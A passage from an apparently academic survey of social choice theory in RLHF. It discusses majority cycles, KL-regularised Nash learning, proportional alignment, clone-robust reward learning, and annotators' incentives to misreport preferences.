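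Liu and colleagues extend both results to annotators who tend to favor some responses over others, and conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences. This conclusion is too strong, because each ranking in their extended model follows the Plackett–Luce formula. The share of the population that prefers one response to another therefore follows Bradley–Terry exactly, and a reward function can represent the population perfectly. Cycles appear only because a small group of annotators is a noisy sample of the population. For any fixed list of responses with different rewards, these cycles disappear as the number of annotators grows. Cycles in the population itself require people to hold different values, as in the table of 20 annotators.

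Real data are more informative. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, had two panels of five professional designers compare images by four AI models. One panel judged five criteria, such as color harmony, and the other judged four, such as spatial accuracy, with 80 prompts for each criterion. The researchers looked for prompts on which a panel's majorities formed a cycle, and made the same check on random groups of five people and four items from older datasets:

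| Data | Share with a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| AI-made graphic designs, by criterion | 6–15% |
| AI-made images in HPSv2 | 6.0% |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| Films | 14.6% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

Cycles are therefore fairly common in small panels, but rarer than they would be by chance. No individual designer's choices contained a cycle, so the cycles in the design data came from combining people's opinions. But 47% of the pairs split 3–2, where one changed vote reverses the result, so larger panels would probably remove some of these cycles. A maximal lottery would also randomize less often than the table suggests, because one item can beat all the others even when those others form a cycle.

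The low rates don't rule out opposing camps among the designers, although Zhu and colleagues interpret them as evidence of a weak common taste instead. If two camps differ in size and everyone within a camp submits the same ranking, the larger camp wins every contest and no cycle can occur, as in the lock-picking profile.

Some developers treat cycles as errors to correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which curated a large preference dataset, attributes them to near-ties, subjective tasks and conflicts between groups of annotators. When labels form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model, its pipeline corrects them or gives them less weight. This is reasonable for near-ties, but it also removes evidence of any real disagreement between groups of annotators.

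A language model can produce so many answers that no single one is likely to beat all the rest, even if there are no cycles among the responses that annotators see. Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that the majority principle still applies to the *Smith set*, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat everything outside it. If a model is asked to summarize the French Revolution, this set might contain many good summaries, any of which would be acceptable. This works if cycles only connect answers of similar quality, but if a chain of majorities leads from a bad answer back to a good one in the Smith set, the bad answer is in the set too.

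### Narrow majorities and the KL penalty

A policy that follows the majority can ignore nearly half the population. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two responses that split voters almost 50–50. Without a penalty, both RLHF and Nash learning always give the response that is slightly ahead. If a few people change their minds, the policy switches completely to the other response.

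The KL penalty softens this. Suppose 51% prefer the first response and the reference model is equally likely to give either. At the penalized equilibrium, the odds of the first response over the second are exp(0.01/τ). The model then gives the first response 52.5% of the time at τ = 0.1, 73% at τ = 0.01 and more than 99.9% at τ = 0.001.

Standard RLHF can even reproduce the vote shares exactly. Xiao and colleagues argue that if three annotators prefer one response and two prefer another, a fair model would produce them 60% and 40% of the time. They call this *preference matching* and show that, when the pairwise shares follow Bradley–Terry, a policy achieves it by making each response's probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the fitted reward. This policy is optimal under RLHF when the reference model is uniform and β = 1. At lower values of β, the model produces the majority's preferred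 response more often than its share of the vote.

The penalty makes the result depend on the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers the lock-picking request with A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%. At τ = 0.1, the Nash learning policy still gives A 69% of the time and B only 30%, even though B is the Condorcet winner. At τ = 0.01, it gives B more than 99.9% of the time.

Most comparisons of voting rules for AI training leave out the regularization penalty. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, the rule behind Nash learning. Borda, the rule behind standard RLHF, still fails key axioms when regularized. The paper presents these results as a principled reason to prefer the practical algorithms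 that correspond to the von Neumann winner.

This correction is useful because nearly all real systems use a penalty. But a weak penalty doesn't fix every problem. As τ approaches zero, the penalized equilibrium in the example with 20 annotators approaches the maximal lottery, so if τ is small enough, C's probability still falls when two annotators move C up their rankings.

### Population-proportional alignment

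Kim and colleagues propose a different standard. Let w(y) be the share of annotators who rank y first. A rule satisfies *population-proportional alignment* if every response gets at least a fraction α of that share:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{w(y)}\ge\alpha$$

Here α must be positive but may depend on the profile, and α = 1 means perfect proportionality. A second axiom, *population-bounded manipulability*, limits how much probability a group can gain for its favorite by misreporting the rest of its ranking. The limit depends on the group's size, and only a group that includes everyone can raise its favorite's probability to 100%.

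| Rule | Monotonicity | Pareto optimality | Proportional alignment | Bounded manipulability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Maximal lottery | No | Yes | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues' rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Random dictatorship picks an annotator at random and returns that person's favorite. It is perfectly proportional, but the developer has to know each annotator's first choice, which pairwise shares don't reveal. For example, if seven of 20 annotators rank ABC, five BCA, four CAB and four CBA, their pairwise shares are the same as those of the 20 annotators in the cycle. But seven of them rank A first, compared with three in the cycle.

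Pairwise shares do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks y first also prefers y to each alternative, so w(y) can't exceed y's worst pairwise share, u(y). Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_z u(z)}$$

The worst pairwise share is also what maximin uses, but maximin elects the response with the highest value, whereas this rule divides the probability among all of them. On the lock-picking profile, the worst shares are 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the rule returns them unchanged, and they match the first choices exactly. In the cycle, the result is only approximately proportional:

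| Response | First choices | Maximal lottery | Worst share u | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 33% | 0.35 | 29% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 0.45 | 38% |
| C | 40% | 17% | 0.40 | 33% |

The maximal lottery gives A twice the probability of C, although far more annotators rank C first. Under the proportional rule, every response gets at least 83% of its share of first choices. A developer can calculate this figure without knowing the first choices, by dividing 1 by the sum of the responses' worst pairwise shares. With M responses, though, no method that uses only pairwise shares can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its share of first choices in every profile.

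Proportional alignment also conflicts with Condorcet consistency. If a Condorcet winner gets all the probability, the responses that other people prefer get none. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter s to balance the two goals, multiplying each u(y) by exp(s·u(y)) before rescaling. At s = 0 this is the proportional rule, and as s grows it approaches maximin, which elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. On the lock-picking profile, s = 10 gives B 92% of the probability.

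In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, RLHF and Nash learning produced recommendations that beat a randomly chosen film about 78% and 77% of the time, but they gave some people's favorite films zero probability. The proportional rule's recommendations beat a random film only 60% of the time, but every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. Raising s increased the win rate to 78% and reduced proportionality to zero.

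The results with a language model are weaker. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on artificial preferences over colors and on preferences that GPT-4.1 generated for two kinds of user groups:

| Data | Win rate: proportional rule | Win rate: DPO | Lowest α: proportional rule | Lowest α: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors | 62% | 86% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Level of expertise | 76% | 77% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
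| Style | 84% | 85% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The proportional rule had a higher α each time, but the difference was tiny for expertise. For colors, one group's favorite still got less than a tenth of its proportional share, and the win rate was much lower. Kim and colleagues describe these results as initial evidence and note that measuring proportionality in a language model is difficult, since someone has to decide which group each generated response belongs to.

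### When answers shouldn't be random

When majority preferences form a cycle, a maximal lottery gives different answers to the same question, and so does a proportional policy on almost any divisive prompt. Language models already vary their answers because they sample their words, but differences in wording are easier to accept than a model helping one person and refusing the next for no reason either could discover.

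Liu and colleagues consider the randomness a benefit because a model that always gives the most popular answer suppresses minority opinions. But Nash learning without a penalty helps minorities only when there is no Condorcet winner. The two annotators who want the lock-picking lesson never get it, although they make up 40% of the group. If the majorities had formed a cycle, a much smaller group might have got its favorite answer a third of the time.

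Proportional alignment protects minorities more reliably, but it doesn't work for refusals. If a model explains lock-picking 40% of the time, anyone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting an explanation at least once, so the majority that voted for refusal gets very little of what it wanted. Liu and colleagues' concern about minorities applies especially to prompts that ask for opinions instead of facts. Repeating those prompts does no harm, since the user just sees another view.

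## Duplicate responses and strategic annotators

A response's reward can change even when nobody's preferences do. In the lock-picking example, Borda and standard reward learning rank A above B only because the data also contain C, which every annotator ranks directly below A. Developers can therefore change the winner by adding or removing a version of an answer, and annotators can change it by misreporting what they think of C.

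### Independence of clones

Two responses are *clones* if every annotator ranks them next to each other, as all five do with A and C. They need not be equally good. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that removing one of two clones shouldn't change the winner, unless the removed clone was the winner, in which case the other clone should win. This property, *independence of clones*, is much weaker than Arrow's independence condition, which applies to any third response.

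Borda violates it because a slightly worse clone gives its original a point from every annotator, but gives a rival a point only from annotators who prefer the rival. Suppose the lock-picking data contain k worse versions of A, all ranked directly below A, and j worse versions of B, all ranked directly below B. A's total is then 5k + 2j + 2 and B's is 3k + 5j + 3, so A wins exactly when 2k > 3j + 1. Adding one clumsy explanation makes A win. Adding a badly worded refusal then makes B win again, and two more clumsy explanations return the win to A. Under plurality, clones instead hurt each other by splitting their supporters' first-place votes.

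Condorcet methods elect B with or without C. A clone can change their result only when there is no Condorcet winner. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three responses tie under Copeland's rule with one win each. Adding a slightly worse clone of A gives A and C two wins each but leaves B with one, so B drops out of the tie. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) reports that only a few rules avoid such effects altogether. They include ranked pairs (with suitable tie-breaking), single transferable vote, and Schulze's rule, which compares two responses by the strongest chain of majorities leading from each to the other.

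### Near-copies in sampled responses

Language models produce clones more easily than political parties, which have to recruit them. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's probability is often concentrated on a few kinds of answer, so repeated sampling returns the same answer with different wording, order or length. The number of versions then depends on how the developer samples and filters responses, not on what people want. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to detect.

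Delemazure looked for clones in the Habermas Machine rankings of statements written by a language model. Of the 2,581 profiles, 36.5% contained at least one pair of clones, compared with 17.3% for random rankings. Small groups and near-unanimous rankings account for part of this, so the figure doesn't directly measure how similar the statements were.

Two alternatives are near-clones here if at least one person, but no more than 20% of people, ranked another alternative between them. The next table shows how often removing one of the two left the result unchanged in Tideman's sense.

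| Rule | Habermas Machine, clones | Habermas Machine, near-clones | Scottish local elections, near-clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% | 94% |
| Single transferable vote | 100% | 85% | 94% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% | 84% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% | 84% |

Borda's result usually stays the same when a clone is removed, but it changes more often than the results of rules designed to resist clones. All four rules do worse with near-clones.

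Delemazure proves that no rule that follows the majority when there are two candidates can always ignore near-clones, even when they are arbitrarily close to perfect clones. Suppose k annotators rank abc, k rank cba and one ranks acb. Every annotator ranks b and c next to each other, so they are clones. All but one rank a and b next to each other, so they are near-clones. If a wins, b should win once a is removed, but c beats b by one vote. If b wins, c should win once b is removed, but a beats c by one vote. If c wins, b should win once c is removed, but a beats b by one vote.

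### Giving crowded responses less weight

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) measures how close two responses are by their distance in a space, such as a text embedding space, instead of by their ranks. A learning method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that when a response is added within ε of an existing one, the two get rewards within δ of each other and no existing response's reward changes by more than δ.

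Standard Bradley–Terry learning lacks this property. Suppose the lock-picking data also contain three rewordings of the refusal B that annotators can't tell apart from it, so that each refusal wins half its comparisons with the other refusals. A's average pairwise share falls from 0.70 to 0.52, because its unanimous win over C is now one of five pairings instead of one of two. B's share falls only from 0.60 to 0.54, so B overtakes A.

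Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give each response a a weight w(a), the fraction of the whole space that is closer to a than to any other response in the data. The weighted loss is

$$L_w(r)=\sum_{a\neq b}w(a)\,w(b)\,P(a\text{ over }b)\,\log\left(1+\exp\left(r(b)-r(a)\right)\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_a w(a)\,r(a)^2$$

Three responses at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square have weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth response is added at (0.9,1), it gets a weight of 0.395 and the weight of its neighbor at (1,1) falls to 0.025, while the other two lose little. The pair's combined weight is 0.42, close to the 0.375 that the response at (1,1) had alone.

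Minimizing this loss ranks responses by a weighted Borda score, in which each opponent counts in proportion to its weight. If A, B and C each represent a third of the space, the four refusals share B's third, and A stays first with the same reward as before. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes only gradually with distance and the recorded shares match the population's. This guarantee is compatible with Delemazure's theorem, which concerns winners, because a small change in reward can still reverse the order of two responses with nearly equal rewards.

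However, the weights don't undo the effect of C in the original profile. Suppose the embedding places A and C close together and gives them a quarter of the weight each, leaving half for B. If each response counts as half a win against itself, A still comes first, with a weighted score of 0.575 to B's 0.55. The guarantee doesn't cover this case because it concerns near-copies that annotators choose about equally often, and all five annotators prefer A to C. As before, B comes first only if C's weight is below one fifth.

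The choice of embedding can therefore decide the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that, with this method, developers specify when two responses count as close instead of finding duplicates. An embedding that mostly captures topic might place a refusal to discuss lock-picking near an explanation of it, although people react to the two very differently.

Reducing the weight of common answers also conflicts with the goal of preserving average utility. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues found that RLHF loses the least average utility when the comparisons follow the reference model's own distribution of responses, and the weighting deliberately departs from that distribution.

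Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotators, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The researchers trained neural networks on datasets with and without extra near-copies. Under the standard loss, adding the near-copies shifted the highest average reward from descriptions about romance to those about art. Under the weighted loss, the averages barely changed.

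The researchers computed the weights over a cube in the embedding space and report similar results for other choices of space. The experiment shows that the problem can occur with text, but they designed the dataset to contain it. They don't estimate how common near-copies are in real preference data, and they expect ordinary descriptions of Paris to be more balanced.

Maximal lotteries handle exact copies without an embedding, since the copies share the probability that a single copy would have had. But Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies can change the lottery no matter how similar they are to the original. Suppose 50.1% of annotators prefer A to B, so the lottery always returns A. Now add a slightly different version of A that beats the original but loses to B, both by the same margin as before. The three responses form a cycle with equal margins, so each gets a probability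 of one third, and B's probability rises from zero to one third. As with other narrow majorities, a KL penalty would soften this jump.

### Misreporting a preference

Annotators can also change A's score through its comparison with C. Suppose two of the three who rank B, A, C report B, C, A instead:

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 1 | B | A | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |

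The Borda totals change from 7 for A, 6 for B and 2 for C to 5, 6 and 4, so B wins instead of A. In pairwise data, each of the two annotators has changed only one label, choosing the clumsy explanation over the clear one. A Bradley–Terry fit to these labels puts B ahead of A by 0.27, whereas a fit to the honest labels puts A ahead by 0.31.

Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out this incentive when they showed that reward learning follows Borda. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests Condorcet methods as one possible defense. Condorcet methods would remove the incentive here, because B already wins under honest reports, but they create other incentives to misreport elsewhere. In the earlier cycle with nine annotators, four rank ABC, three BCA and two CAB, and maximin, Kemeny and ranked pairs all elect A. If the three BCA annotators report CBA instead,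 C becomes the Condorcet winner, which they prefer to A.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A rule is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get a better result by misreporting, whatever the others report. A rule is a dictatorship if one fixed annotator's favorite always wins. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship if it accepts every possible ranking, always returns a single winner without using chance, and allows at least three responses to win.

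The theorem guarantees that a voter can gain by lying in some profile, but not that such profiles are common or that anyone could recognize one. Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fernandez (2023) observe in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* that a successful lie may depend on everyone else's reports, which voters rarely know. They therefore study a weaker requirement, that voters who see only the winner never regret being honest. A voter regrets honesty if, given that winner, some other report could have led to a better result and could never have led to a worse one. Borda, plurality, Dowdall, Copeland and maximin can all cause such regret. Veto does not if ties are broken in a fixed order and there are at least m − 1 voters for m alternatives.

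An RLHF annotator knows even less, having seen a few pairs and none of the other labels, but some lies don't require that knowledge. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that an extra record in which C beats A never improves A's position relative to B. An annotator who mainly wants refusals (B) to beat good explanations (A) can therefore choose the bad explanation (C) over the good one. The risk is that C wins, which is the worst result for that annotator.

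A single annotator also has little influence over a large dataset. If a large population splits as the five annotators do, about a fifth of the labels comparing A with C would have to be false before B overtook A. A third of the people who favor refusal would have to lie for that to happen, which is unlikely unless they coordinate.

In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) simulated ten coordinated manipulators who knew only how preferences were distributed and tried to elect a chosen candidate under Borda. In one test, with six candidates and moderately varied preferences, the chosen candidate was second in the typical ranking. Not counting elections that candidate would have won anyway, the manipulators succeeded in 68% of elections with 100 honest voters and 5% with 600.

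Manipulation did little damage even when it often worked. In these simulations and in tests on real Irish ballots, the honest voters' Borda score for the winner fell by at most about 4% on average. Ten extra votes can elect a candidate only if that candidate is already popular. But a small loss in Borda points could still be a large loss in utility for a minority.

Simulations of manipulation don't measure how often real annotators lie. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also uses only hypothetical cases, such as labelers who misreport their preferences to spread a favored narrative. A contractor paid per label probably has little reason to care which answers a future model gives. An interest group that volunteers as annotators would have a stronger incentive to lie, as would users who know that their ratings will shape the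 model.

### Removing the incentive and what it costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues study k labelers who each have a reward that is linear in known features. A labeler can misreport by labeling pairs according to different weights than their own. Some methods for diverse preferences fit a separate reward to each person and then maximize the average, so a labeler can gain by exaggerating. In the worst case, a single labeler can ruin the policy by faking a strong preference about a feature nobody cares about.

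They also prove that any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. The reason is easiest to see for dictatorships. Suppose each of k labelers has a personal favorite worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, and all of them value another response at 0.99. A dictator, even one chosen at random, picks their own favorite, which gives an average of 1/k, while the response they all value would have given 0.99.

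Their alternative, *Pessimistic Median of MLEs*, only approximately removes the incentive:

1. Fit a Bradley–Terry reward to each person's labels separately.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights for each person.
3. For each feature, take the median weight over people.
4. Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable medians within those ranges.

If five people's weights on a feature are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 3, the median is 0, and it stays 0 if the last person claims 300 instead of 3. The guarantee also requires that the policy can adjust each feature independently of the others. Otherwise, people could gain by giving up influence on one feature to get more on another.

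With d features, k people and n labels per person, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), provided each person's labels cover everything a policy might do. The bound on lost average reward has one term proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k√(d/n), so n has to rise with the square of k to stop the second term from growing. The method therefore needs many labels from each person, but typical RLHF data come from many people who each label a few pairs.

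The claim that the policy approaches the best average reward also depends on the median approaching the mean. In the college assistant example, the median effect of mentioning grants is −1 and the mean is 3.2, no matter how many people the developer asks. A median limits the effect of exaggeration because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so it also limits the effect of strong preferences that are real.

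Other researchers use payments to encourage honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical. In some theoretical models, no participant can do better by misreporting, even without special measures. *The Alignment Game* (2025) proves this for two parties who repeatedly select a model's outputs for further training.

More surprisingly, Wojtowicz and colleagues find that labelers never gain by lying in pooled RLHF if utilities are linear, honest labelers always choose the option they prefer, and the model later faces the same mix of choices that people labeled. The model picks between two options with the probabilities that its fitted reward predicts. This has the same effect on everyone's utility as settling each choice by asking a random labeler. A false label can only shift that choice away from what the labeler wants.

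This is consistent with the lock-picking example, where lying helps the annotator because further training moves the policy toward the response with the highest reward. A false label about A and C can therefore determine whether the model refuses. An annotator could not gain this way if the model merely reproduced the vote shares.

If every labeler is equally likely to settle each choice, the procedure is a random dictatorship. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested it on preferences they had fitted to people's real choices. Compared with the model that maximizes total utility, it lost 15.7% of the achievable gain over random choice for kidney allocation, 26.0% for chatbot responses, 31.0% for food donations and 41.8% for trolley problems.

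The losses can be arbitrarily large when a few people have a strong preference and most people mildly prefer the opposite. In the college example, a random dictatorship would mention the grant only one time in five, although always mentioning it gives the highest average utility.
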